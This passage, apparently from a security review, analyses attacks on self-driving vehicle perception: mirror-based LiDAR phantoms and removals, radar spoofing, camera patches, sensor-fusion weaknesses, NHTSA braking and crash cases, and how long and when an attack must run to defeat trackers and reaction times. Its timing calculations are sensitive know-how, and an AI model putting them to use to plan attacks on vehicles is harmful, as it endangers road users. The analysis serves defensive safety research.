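Timing randomisation and authentication are designed to reject pulses from other sources, but a mirror redirects the LiDAR's own pulses, which have the correct timing and gap. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to insert and remove objects without any electronics.

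For an insertion, the mirror deflects a pulse onto another surface, such as a wall or the side of the vehicle itself. The echo returns by the same route. The sensor calculates the distance as if the light had travelled in a straight line:

measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the other surface

An attacker can insert an object by using a mirror to deflect the sensor's pulses onto a surface such as a wall. If the mirror is 6 metres from the sensor and the wall is 4 metres from the mirror, the sensor records a point 10 metres away, behind the mirror. To remove an object, an attacker deflects pulses that would otherwise hit it. If those pulses hit the road and reflect back to the sensor, the software may record open ground where the object stands.

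The researchers tested both attacks on a Kia Soul with a newer LiDAR and Autoware. For insertion, the smallest mirror array produced an "unknown" object, and larger ones produced a "car" with 65% and then 74% confidence. With Autoware driving at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom object in every successful attack. The angle of the mirrors determined when the phantom appeared. In one arrangement it appeared before the car entered a turn, and in another it appeared only a few metres ahead and caused an abrupt emergency stop.

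The evidence for removal is weaker. A mirror hid a 50-centimetre traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car at every angle tested, and Autoware marked the space as free. Yahia and colleagues did not let the car drive towards the hidden cone. The mirror stood between the car and the cone, so it was itself an obstacle that a camera might have detected. The insertion tests, like those by Sato and colleagues, were run at low speed, so they do not show how the car would react in normal traffic.

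### Radar and cameras

Similar attacks are possible on radar, which uses radio waves instead of light. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, describes some attackers who imitate the radar's signal to create a false object, shift a detected object or falsify its direction. Others hide an object by overwhelming the receiver. Some attacks need no prior knowledge of the signal, because the attacker can estimate its pattern from earlier transmissions. Specially designed tags can also create or hide objects by changing how radar waves reflect, without transmitting anything.

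Distance limits radar attacks, because the false signal weakens on its way to the vehicle. Hiding an object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the receiver. Shifting an object, the radar equivalent of a move-in or move-out, requires a long and consistent sequence of false signals. Radar attacks matter for ordinary cars too, since automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings often rely on radar.

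Against cameras, attackers use printed patches, projected images, infrared light and lasers. A printed pattern stays the same while the camera's view of it changes with distance, angle and lighting, so researchers design each patch to work across a range of views. In the classification by Zhang and colleagues (2025), patches that insert an object typically work for only a single frame, while patches that remove one can work in every frame. A tracker that requires more than one detection to confirm an object would reject a false object that appears in a single frame, so an inserted object has to persist across frames as well as look realistic.

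### What happens when the sensors disagree?

If an attack affects one sensor, its effect on the vehicle depends on how the software combines that sensor with the others. Suppose that a camera and a LiDAR each produce a list of objects. An *any-sensor rule* accepts an object if either list contains it, while an *agreement rule* requires it to be in both. With radar as a third source, the software could also require two out of three. If the attack affects only the LiDAR and the other sensors work correctly, the results are:

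| Attack on the LiDAR | Any-sensor rule | Agreement rule | Two out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | false object accepted | false object rejected | false object rejected |
| Removal | real object kept | real object lost | real object kept |

An any-sensor rule therefore makes insertion easier, and an agreement rule makes removal easier. The choice also affects ordinary driving. Suppose two sensors each miss a real object in 5% of frames and report a false one in 1%, with independent errors. An any-sensor rule misses the real object in only 0.25% of frames but accepts a false one in about 2%. An agreement rule accepts a false one in only 0.01% of frames but misses the real one in almost 10%.

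Requiring two of the three sensors to agree avoids both problems as long as the two that aren't attacked work. In the dark, a camera may miss a pedestrian. If an attacker hides the same pedestrian from the LiDAR, only the radar can still detect them, and one detection is not enough. Object lists from other vehicles could add another source, but an attacker could falsify those as well.

Autoware's tracker resembles an any-sensor rule when several of its input channels are allowed to start a track. Its planner receives laser points as well as tracked objects, but the points offer little protection against an attack on the LiDAR. They come from the same sensor, so they include any points the attacker inserted and lack any the attacker erased.

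Many newer systems combine the sensors with a trained neural network instead of an explicit rule. One of the nine detectors that Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested, LoGoNet, combines camera images with LiDAR this way. The attacks changed only the LiDAR data, but the intact images helped very little. Inserting the densest false vehicles at a fixed place succeeded in 37% of cases, compared with 32–37% for the detectors that used a single LiDAR frame. Removal succeeded in practically every case when no points remained in the sector. When a tenth of the points remained, LoGoNet lost the vehicle in 68% of cases, slightly fewer than the 71–77% for the single-frame detectors. This is only one design, but it shows that adding a camera does not guarantee protection against corrupted LiDAR data.

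An attacker can also target systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe one attack that alters only LiDAR data, in regions where the LiDAR dominates the combined result. Another uses a specially shaped object that neither the camera nor the LiDAR detects. Yahia and colleagues point out that a phantom visible only to the LiDAR may still make a cautious system brake, because it looks much like an ordinary camera failure in poor light. Consistency checks that look for such conflicts also struggle to tell an attack from a normal fault.

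Few studies have measured how much protection combining sensors provides. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey by Zhang and colleagues (2025), researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors. Success rates for the other 55 may overstate their effect on a vehicle whose other sensors still work.

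## What danger follows from a false obstacle, and what from a missed one?

If the vehicle's other sensors don't rule out a false obstacle, the vehicle usually brakes, which endangers whoever is behind it. It may also swerve into a lane with real traffic, or abandon a manoeuvre halfway, such as an overtake that has already taken it into the oncoming lane. If the false obstacle persists, the vehicle may stay stopped in traffic. If the vehicle misses a real obstacle, it brakes too late or not at all, and hits the obstacle.

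Errors in distance and speed can cause the same harms. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the mean time between failures of automated vehicles, divides perception errors into those that overstate the risk and those that understate it. The vehicle may brake needlessly if perception reports an object as nearer or slower than it is, and may brake too late if perception reports it as farther away or faster. Many errors do no harm because they don't change the planner's decision. For example, failing to detect the car ahead may not matter if that car is pulling away.

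### A rear-end crash after a false obstacle

Suppose one car follows another at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a gap of 10 metres. The car in front makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard.

1. For the first 1.5 seconds, only the first car slows down. It loses 12 m/s, and the gap shrinks by ½ × 8 × 1.5², or 9 metres.
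2. The second car starts braking with 1 metre left. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the closing speed stays at 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h.
3. The cars touch about 1.6 seconds after the first one began to brake. By then the first car is almost stationary, while the second is still travelling at about 48 km/h.

A simple rule gives the gap that the second driver needs. If that driver brakes in the same way as the first car but later, then:

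gap lost = speed lost by the first car × reaction time of the second driver

A complete stop from 50 km/h shrinks the gap by 13.9 m/s × 1.5 s, or about 21 metres, so the cars do not touch if the gap is larger than that. If the first car brakes for only one second and then continues at its reduced speed, it loses 8 m/s and the gap shrinks by 12 metres, which is still enough for a collision in this example. If it brakes for half a second, the gap shrinks by only 6 metres and the cars do not collide.

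Oboril and colleagues made a similar calculation for two cars at 130 km/h. They found that a one-second false alarm that makes the first car brake at 8 m/s² can cause a severe crash only if the second car is less than 20 metres behind. At that speed, a car covers 20 metres in about 0.55 seconds, so only a driver following very closely would be at risk. Oboril and colleagues do not state the second driver's reaction time. By the rule above, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds would lose only 12 metres of the gap, so the 20-metre limit looks cautious.

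### A collision with a missed obstacle

Now suppose that the obstacle is a real, stationary car and the driverless car fails to detect it. At 50 km/h, it hits the stationary car at full speed if it never detects it. If detection comes late, the impact speed depends on the distance that remains. A car that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² has these outcomes:

| Initial speed | Obstacle first detected at | Speed at impact |
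|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 19 m | stops just in time |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 29 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 10 m | 43 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 100 m | stops just in time |
| 130 km/h | 50 m | 101 km/h |

Travelling speed affects impact speed much more when a vehicle fails to detect a stationary obstacle than when it brakes for a false one and is hit from behind. In the rear-end collision, both cars are moving in the same direction, and the closing speed can't exceed the speed the first car loses before the second driver reacts. If the second driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and both cars brake equally hard, the limit is 43 km/h, whether they start at 50 or 130 km/h. An inattentive driver could hit the first car much faster. A vehicle that fails to detect a stationary obstacle hits it at its full travelling speed, minus whatever it loses by braking late.

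The two errors also endanger different people. A false obstacle can cause a rear-end crash, often between two cars whose structures protect the occupants, while a missed obstacle may be a pedestrian, who has no such protection.

### Unneeded braking on public roads

Ordinary faults, with no known attacker, provide evidence of what unneeded braking does in traffic. The main US cases are:

| Vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes | Injury reports | Latest known status |
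|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y (695,000) | about 25,900 reports | 0 | 0 | closed without a recall, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord (about 3 million) | 2,876 complaints | 47 | 93 | engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport (295,125) | 475 reports | 3 | 3 | pending, December 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz (421,078) | 376 reports | 4 | 4 | recall, May 2026 |
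| Cruise robotaxis (1,194) | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 | closed after a recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox driverless vehicles (258) | 4 collisions | 4 | 3 | closed after a recall, March 2025 |

The Tesla case has the most reports. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically described losing 10–20 mph (16–32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many complaints mentioned sunny roads with shadows. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 7–13 metres, by the rule above. Most highway drivers leave more room than that, which helps explain why NHTSA identified no collisions.

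Tesla drivers also typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, so the absence of crashes does not show that the same fault would be harmless in a driverless car. NHTSA closed the investigation partly because it saw little evidence of a hazard and reports had fallen to three in the first half of 2026. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

The Honda cases involve automatic emergency braking, which can be much more abrupt. Carrier Management (2024) reports 2,876 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, while NHTSA itself had received 1,294. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can demand a recall. The investigation appears to still be open. Injury reports outnumbered crashes by at least 46, so hard braking probably hurt some people without any collision. Honda suggested that some customers might not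 have understood the system's limits.

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a similar but smaller problem in the Insight and Passport. The status page *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025) listed that investigation as pending, with no recall.

The fault behind Hyundai's recall is more like a distance error than a false object. Auto123's *Hyundai recalls 421,000 Vehicles in U.S. over braking issue* attributes it to camera software that was too sensitive to objects ahead and misjudged how close they were. The cars braked too early for real objects. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) reports that in all four crashes, vehicles following closely hit the Hyundais from behind.

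Cruise and Zoox are the most relevant cases for driverless cars. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) found that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes involving hard braking. Four of these injured a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The count of 7,632 hard-braking events includes every event above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, and many may have been justified.

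All four Zoox collisions in NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) involved vulnerable road users. When the recall was announced, Claims Journal (2025) reported that two of them were rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists.

Sometimes a road user behind the vehicle triggered the braking. According to NHTSA (2025), a Zoox vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached rapidly from the rear. Cruise attributed its own braking fault to wrong predictions about close followers, as well as to wrongly perceived risks ahead. Braking in response to a close follower is especially dangerous because the follower has the least room to stop. Random false obstacles would usually appear at safer moments, but an attacker could wait until another vehicle was close behind.

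In its Cruise investigation, NHTSA reviewed cases in which vehicles became immobilised in traffic and found that none had led to a crash or injury. It considered the risk heavily dependent on where the vehicle stops and whether its hazard lights make it easy to notice. A car stopped on a fast road at night would be more dangerous than one on a quiet city street.

### Crashes into objects that were really there

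The recorded harm from missed or misjudged objects is much more severe than from false obstacles. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or other obstacle in its path. These 211 crashes resulted in 14 deaths, across 13 fatal crashes, and 49 injuries.

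In a fatal 2023 crash in Virginia, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid the crash.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long the hazard would have been visible, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds, while an alert driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs little more than 100 metres to stop. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

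NHTSA attributed these crashes to disengaged drivers in situations beyond Autopilot's ability to detect hazards or plan a path, so the software may have detected some of the objects and still failed to respond. The crashes show what happens when neither the software nor the driver brakes, but not how often perception was at fault. Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 to address how Autopilot kept drivers engaged.

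A later investigation found clearer evidence of perception failure. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision and relies only on cameras. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. It also found other crashes in similar conditions where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

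NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026. It covers more than 3 million vehicles, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data on the nine crashes (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was in use in two fatal crashes in 2024. NHTSA found that both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) at night when they hit stationary vehicles. By January 2025, its investigation had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, though these included other, comparable Ford vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates major US transport accidents, concluded that drivers had relied too much on the system in both fatal crashes.

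The Ford case also shows how preventing one error can make the other worse. Automotive Dive reports that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to inhibit responses at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above. Ignoring doubtful stationary objects at high speed avoids needless stops, but the system may also drive into a real stationary vehicle.

### Is a missed obstacle always more dangerous?

In a single incident, an attack that hides a real object is usually more dangerous than one that inserts a false one. A vehicle that misses a stationary object in its path will hit it unless a driver or another system intervenes. A false obstacle causes a rear-end crash only if another vehicle is following too closely to stop.

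Road cases also suggest that missed obstacles are deadlier than false ones. About 6% of the 211 frontal Autopilot crashes were fatal, whereas NHTSA recorded no deaths in its investigations of unneeded braking by Tesla, Cruise and Zoox vehicles. The figures do not allow a precise comparison, because reporting methods differed and severe crashes are more likely to reach investigators.

Oboril and colleagues also consider false alarms less important than missed objects, but only for cars following a lane on German motorways. In their traffic data, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and triggered sustained emergency braking. Their estimate of crash severity also leaves out secondary collisions, such as when a car hit from behind is pushed into another lane.

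In dense traffic, a false obstacle can be as dangerous as a missed one. A driver following 10 metres behind at 50 km/h is only 0.7 seconds behind the car in front. The example above ends with a closing speed of 43 km/h, and Oboril and colleagues treat a speed difference above 30 km/h as enough for severe or fatal injuries. If several cars are following closely, they may also collide one after another.

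A heavy vehicle behind makes a crash more likely and more harmful. A lorry that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs a gap of about 28 metres instead of 21 to avoid the car in the example. When two cars of equal mass collide and move on together, each changes speed by half the closing speed, or about 22 km/h here. If a 30-tonne lorry hits a 2-tonne car at the same closing speed, the car's speed changes by about 40 km/h.

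A rear-end collision can seriously injure a motorcyclist even at a speed that would do little harm to someone inside a car. The Zoox and Cruise cases show that this is a practical concern. Missing a real obstacle can be less dangerous than detecting a false one, for example if the obstacle is a light object that the vehicle can hit without losing control.

Insertion can also injure more people in total than a single successful removal if the attacker can repeat it, even when the risk per vehicle is low. A device or pattern at one place on the road might make every passing vehicle in a fleet brake, especially if they all run the same software. Cruise recorded ten crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events, or about one per 760. If that rate applied to an attack that caused 5,000 hard stops, six or seven crashes would follow. This is only an illustration, since the Cruise events included justified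 braking and some began because another road user was close behind.

### Is there a record of real attacks?

In their published findings, the investigators attributed these failures to software, poor visibility and inattentive drivers. They reported no deliberate attack on a vehicle's perception on a public road, but they could have missed one because they were looking for defects, not attackers.

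An attack that caused only a brief stop might look exactly like an ordinary fault. The Tesla drivers who complained of braking with nothing ahead could have given the same description if someone had projected an image or sent false signals. There is no evidence that anyone did, and the pattern of complaints fits a software problem much better.

Serious crashes may also leave little evidence. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found that Tesla received automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or similar safety device had deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that the automatic system had not reported to Tesla. In its later FSD investigation, NHTSA said that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

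NTSB asked NHTSA to use federal data standards as a benchmark for recording what automated controls do before and during a crash, and later closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". Even a complete record of control actions would show only whether a car braked. To find out why it did or didn't, investigators would also need the sensor data and perhaps physical evidence from the roadside.

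Outsiders have even less information, because redactions in federal crash records limit what they can learn about the causes of crashes (Hill and Parkinson, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

How much the absence of reports shows depends on how likely an attack is to be recognised. If each attack has an independent chance q of leading to a public report, then:

probability of no reports after N attacks = (1 − q)^N

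If each attack had a 1% chance of being recognized, 50 attacks would produce no reports about 60% of the time, and 300 attacks about 5% of the time. With a 10% chance, even 30 attacks would almost always produce at least one report. Nobody knows the actual chance of recognition, but it is probably much higher for a fatal crash than for a brief stop. A lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent attacks that cause serious crashes, but weak evidence against occasional attacks that cause only unexplained braking.

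## How long must an attack last to beat the vehicle's reaction time?

An attack that hides an obstacle causes a collision only if it lasts until the vehicle can no longer stop. The *stopping distance* is what the vehicle covers during its reaction time plus what it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The reaction time runs from when the obstacle becomes perceptible to when the brakes take effect, so it includes the frames the tracker needs to create a track.

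A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 7 metres before the brakes take effect. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs another 16 metres to stop. The *last braking point* is therefore 23 metres from the obstacle. If the obstacle is still hidden at that point, the car will hit it.

Suppose the sensors can first detect the obstacle at 60 metres. The attack then has to cover the 37 metres between 60 and 23, which take 2.7 seconds, or 80 frames at 30 frames per second. This stretch is the *critical window*. An error before it changes nothing, because the car could not have detected the obstacle anyway. An error after it affects only how hard the car hits. In general:

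critical window = detection distance ÷ v − t − v ÷ (2 × a)

With the same reaction time, braking and detection distance, the window shrinks quickly as speed rises:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Critical window | Frames to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 m | 6.0 s | 180 |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 2.7 s | 80 |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 1.7 s | 51 |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 1.0 s | 29 |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 0.3 s | 10 |
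| 90 km/h | 65 m | none | none |

At 90 km/h, the car can't stop for anything it first detects at 60 metres, even without an attack. Vehicles built for fast roads need longer-range sensors, which leave a window even at higher speeds. With detection from 150 metres, the window at 110 km/h is 1.9 seconds. A slippery road shortens the window. If the car at 50 km/h can brake at only 3 m/s², its stopping distance is 39 metres and the window is 1.5 seconds.

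*AdROD* (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test how speed affects a vehicle's ability to stop at a stop sign carrying an adversarial patch. Without the patch, the vehicle stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the patch and no defence, its performance fell rapidly as speed rose.

The 20-metre benchmark that Sato and colleagues (2025) used for 60 km/h leaves out the vehicle's reaction time. A reaction time of half a second would add 8 metres.

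The formula also assumes that the car drives at full speed until the last moment, but most planners brake gently when they can. To stop from 50 km/h at 2 m/s², a car has to perceive the obstacle about 55 metres away. If an attack begins when the car is closer than that, the car is already slowing, so its stopping distance is falling and the attack has to last longer than the formula predicts.

### What the tracker changes

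The hit count H and the reserved age R affect the attack in opposite directions, depending on whether the obstacle already has a track.

Before a track exists, a larger H helps the attacker. Each frame added to H lengthens the reaction time by one frame and shortens the attack needed by one frame. The attack can also have gaps. If the tracker requires six consecutive detections, the attacker only has to break every run of six, for example by hiding the obstacle in every sixth frame. Few attackers could choose their frames this precisely, but random successes can also be enough. An attack with an independent 50% chance of hiding the obstacle in each frame has a roughly even chance of preventing a track throughout the 80-frame window.

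Once a track exists, R helps the defender, because with R at 60 the attacker needs 60 successes in a row. If an attack succeeds in 98% of frames, again independently, it has a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of doing this in any given stretch of 60 frames. The 80-frame window contains 21 such stretches, which raises the chance to about 42%. For a 95% chance in a given stretch, the attack would have to succeed in 99.9% of frames.

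The planner also keeps receiving the obstacle's position during those 60 frames. If the attack on an existing track begins when the car is 57 metres from the obstacle, the tracker deletes the track when the car is about 29 metres away. A planner that brakes gently will have started braking long before then.

A 50% success rate may be enough against an obstacle that has just come into view, but 98% is often too low against one the car is already tracking. These figures assume a strict rule for consecutive detections. The vehicle in *AdROD* began to stop after detecting the sign three times in a short period, and only two of those detections had to be consecutive. An attacker would have to hide the sign in many more frames to defeat that rule.

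### Can 0.2 seconds of blindness cause a crash?

Tracker hijacking can leave a real car without a track for H frames, or 0.2 seconds when H is 6. At 50 km/h, the driverless car travels 2.8 metres in that time. If it would otherwise have stopped 5 metres short of the obstacle, it now stops 2.2 metres short and nobody is hurt. If the gap delays braking at the last braking point, with no margin left, the car hits the obstacle at:

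impact speed = √(2 × a × v × delay)

For a delay of 0.2 seconds, this gives 5.8 m/s, or 21 km/h. The number is surprisingly high because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. Longer delays at the same point have these results:

| Delay at the last braking point | Distance lost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 15 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 21 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 33 km/h |
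| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | 46 km/h |
| 1.2 s or more | 16 m or more | 50 km/h |

A collision at 21 km/h could badly injure a pedestrian, so the claim that a 0.2-second gap can cause a crash is true. But the gap must be timed precisely, and the car must not have begun to brake. If the gap begins at a random moment in the 2.7-second window, it has only about a 7% chance of including the last braking point, and if it does, it delays braking by 0.1 seconds on average.

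When the detector briefly misses an obstacle, the tracker can keep it in the planner's input. With R at 60, the tracker bridges 0.2 seconds of missed detections. With R at 5 and H at 6, it deletes the track after five missed frames and needs six detections to create another. If the detector misses six frames, the planner loses the obstacle for about seven frames.

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated gaps of this kind. They altered the list of objects that reached two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for keeping a distance, rather than attacking a sensor. On a simulated highway, hiding the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average because the emergency controller treated the reappearing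 vehicle as a new object and restarted its assessment.

Such short gaps in detection mattered because the controller braked late. It braked only when the *time to collision*, the distance to the object divided by the closing speed, fell below 1.2 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² from that point can remove a closing speed of up to 52 km/h, but a delay of 0.6 seconds cuts that to 26 km/h. An emergency system that brakes this late can tolerate almost no loss of detection, while a planner that starts slowing earlier has much more margin.

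The exact percentages deserve some caution because the paper's results for runs without errors seem inconsistent. It reports emergency braking in 6.1% of these runs, but their lowest time to collision was 1.6 seconds, which should never have triggered the controller.

The last braking point can also be expressed as a time to collision. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the car must perceive it while the time to collision is at least t + v ÷ (2 × a), which in the example is 1.7 seconds at 50 km/h but only 1.0 second at 22 km/h. These thresholds help to interpret *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which describes an attack on vehicles that share perception data with each other. In simulation, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the ego vehicle's lane. In 4 of 10 runs, this delayed braking until the time to collision had fallen from 2.6 seconds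 to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the ego vehicle was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left, too late to stop. At the same speed, a delay to just under 1.5 seconds would still leave room to stop, so "delayed braking" does not always mean a collision is unavoidable.

### False obstacles need less time

An attacker who inserts an object, or moves one into the path, only has to sustain it long enough to pass the hit count and make the planner brake, not for a whole window. With H at 6, that takes 0.2 seconds plus the planner's delay. If R is 60, the tracker then keeps the false object for another 2 seconds without further attack. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs only 1.7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so six false frames could cause a complete emergency stop. If R is 5, the tracker drops the object after 0.17 seconds, so the attacker has to continue the attack to cause more than a jolt.

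The distance at which a false obstacle appears matters more than how long it lasts. At 50 km/h, a car that first perceives the obstacle 60 metres ahead can stop by braking gently, at 1.8 m/s². If the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the car must brake at 7.4 m/s², which is much more dangerous for anyone following.

In the highway simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, false obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and almost three-quarters of those obstacles lasted less than 0.3 seconds. That share may partly reflect how many short-lived obstacles the researchers chose to insert, but the runs show that such brief obstacles can trigger braking when the controller has no confirmation rule. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, shifting a vehicle from the adjacent lane into the ego lane caused braking in 9 of 12 runs. The ego vehicle lost 11.7 km/h on average,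 about half its speed, within a second.

### Which reaction time should the attacker have to beat?

Researchers and regulators use very different reaction times, partly because they measure different things. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives about 0.1 seconds as the usual time for perception software to process its input. That figure excludes the time taken by track creation, planning and the brakes.

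UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, implies a reaction time of 0.35 seconds for the automated system. When another vehicle cuts in and has been visibly moving sideways for long enough, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds the closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds. The first term is the shortest time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² can still prevent a crash, so the added 0.35 seconds is the time allowed for the system to react.

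The second is a model of a competent and careful human driver, which helps to decide which collisions a system should be able to prevent. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 m/s². This build-up adds about as much stopping distance as a 0.3-second delay before full braking, so the effective reaction time is around 1.45 seconds.

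Studies of driver-assistance systems also need a human reaction time, because the driver is supposed to intervene. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used 2.5 seconds as the average time a driver takes to react to a road hazard. Its attack used patterned patches on the road surface to make a lane-centring system steer out of its lane. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took 0.9 seconds or less on average. Even a driver who reacted as quickly as the UN model assumes would have been too late. But road engineers use 2.5 seconds as a cautious design value, and most drivers react faster, so an attack that takes 2 seconds would not reliably defeat an alert driver.

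For the stationary obstacle at 60 metres, with the car at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s², these values give:

| Reaction time | Basis | Stopping distance | Frames to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 s | UN requirement for automated systems | 21 m | 84 |
| 0.5 s | example in this section | 23 m | 80 |
| 1.45 s | UN model of a careful driver | 36 m | 51 |
| 2.5 s | driver value in the 2020 road-patch study | 51 m | 20 |

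A shorter attack is enough when the vehicle reacts more slowly. An attacker can exploit this by slowing the software down instead of hiding anything. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* describes inputs that raise the processing time from about 0.1 to 3 seconds. In the example, this would increase the total reaction time to 3.4 seconds and the stopping distance to 63 metres. The car would then hit an obstacle even though its sensors had captured it correctly from the start.

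#### The fault-tolerant time interval

Safety engineers handle the same problem with a deadline. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. The mechanism has to detect the fault and bring the vehicle to a safe condition within that interval:

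detection time + reaction time of the safety mechanism < fault-tolerant time interval

Engineers can estimate the interval for brakes or steering from the vehicle's physics, but for a hidden obstacle it depends on when the error begins. In the 50 km/h example, a safety mechanism has up to 2.7 seconds to restore the obstacle to the planner's list if the error begins at 60 metres, and no time if it begins at the last braking point. Designers of protection against random faults can consider how rarely a fault occurs at the worst moment, but an attacker may be able to choose that moment.

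Detecting an attack takes time that the vehicle needs for braking. One defence in *AdROD* confirms an attack only after a tracked sign has been missing for a set number of frames. At higher speeds, the vehicle travels farther during this delay, leaving less distance to brake. The standard's definition also doesn't fit attacks exactly, since a detector that misreads a printed pattern may have no fault in its electronics or code.

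### How should researchers measure success over time?

Most studies of attacks report the share of frames in which the attack worked, which doesn't show whether the successes were consecutive. If an attack hides an obstacle in 60 of 80 frames (75%), those 60 frames may be consecutive, which deletes a track when R is 60. The detector may instead find the obstacle in every fourth frame, so an existing track is never deleted.

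Successes in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, because the frames look alike, so the 30% calculated above for 60 successes in a row is only a reference point. If the failures cluster, an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames can have very long unbroken runs of success.

Other measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames | average effect on the detector | how successes are grouped |
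| Longest run of successes | whether the attack can outlast R | where in the approach the run falls |
| Best rate over n consecutive frames | the attack's strongest stretch | weaker stretches, and where the best one falls |
| Whole-image success | complete disappearance of at least one person | whether that person is in the vehicle's path |
| Braking delay | the effect on stopping distance | runs in which the vehicle never brakes |

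In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested a printed patch that affects a camera only while a sound signal disturbs its image stabilisation. They drove a small automated vehicle towards the patch and searched each video for the stretch of 50, 100 or 150 frames in which the attack succeeded most often. This measure, the best rate over n frames, comes from earlier work. Over the best 150 frames, the patch hid a stop sign 100% of the time and created a false one 86.4% of the time.

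These are long stretches, about 5 seconds if the phone used as the camera recorded 30 frames per second. But each drive began only about 15 metres from the patch. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car travelling faster than about 39 km/h would already be too close to stop in time. The test shows that the effect can last, but not that it would last during the part of a normal approach when the car could still stop.

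#### Complete disappearance

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual scores for detectors exaggerate the danger of patch attacks. Researchers often report a fall in *average precision*, which combines missed objects and false detections into one number. A patch can lower this score by splitting a pedestrian's bounding box into several small ones, or by shrinking the box until it overlaps less than half with the correct one. A car would probably brake in both cases, because it still detects something in its way.

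The alternative measure counts an image as a success only if at least one person has no overlapping box at all. In one comparison, an earlier type of patch made a person disappear completely in only 23% of images, even though it reduced average precision to about 25%, which is low enough to suggest near-total failure of the detector.

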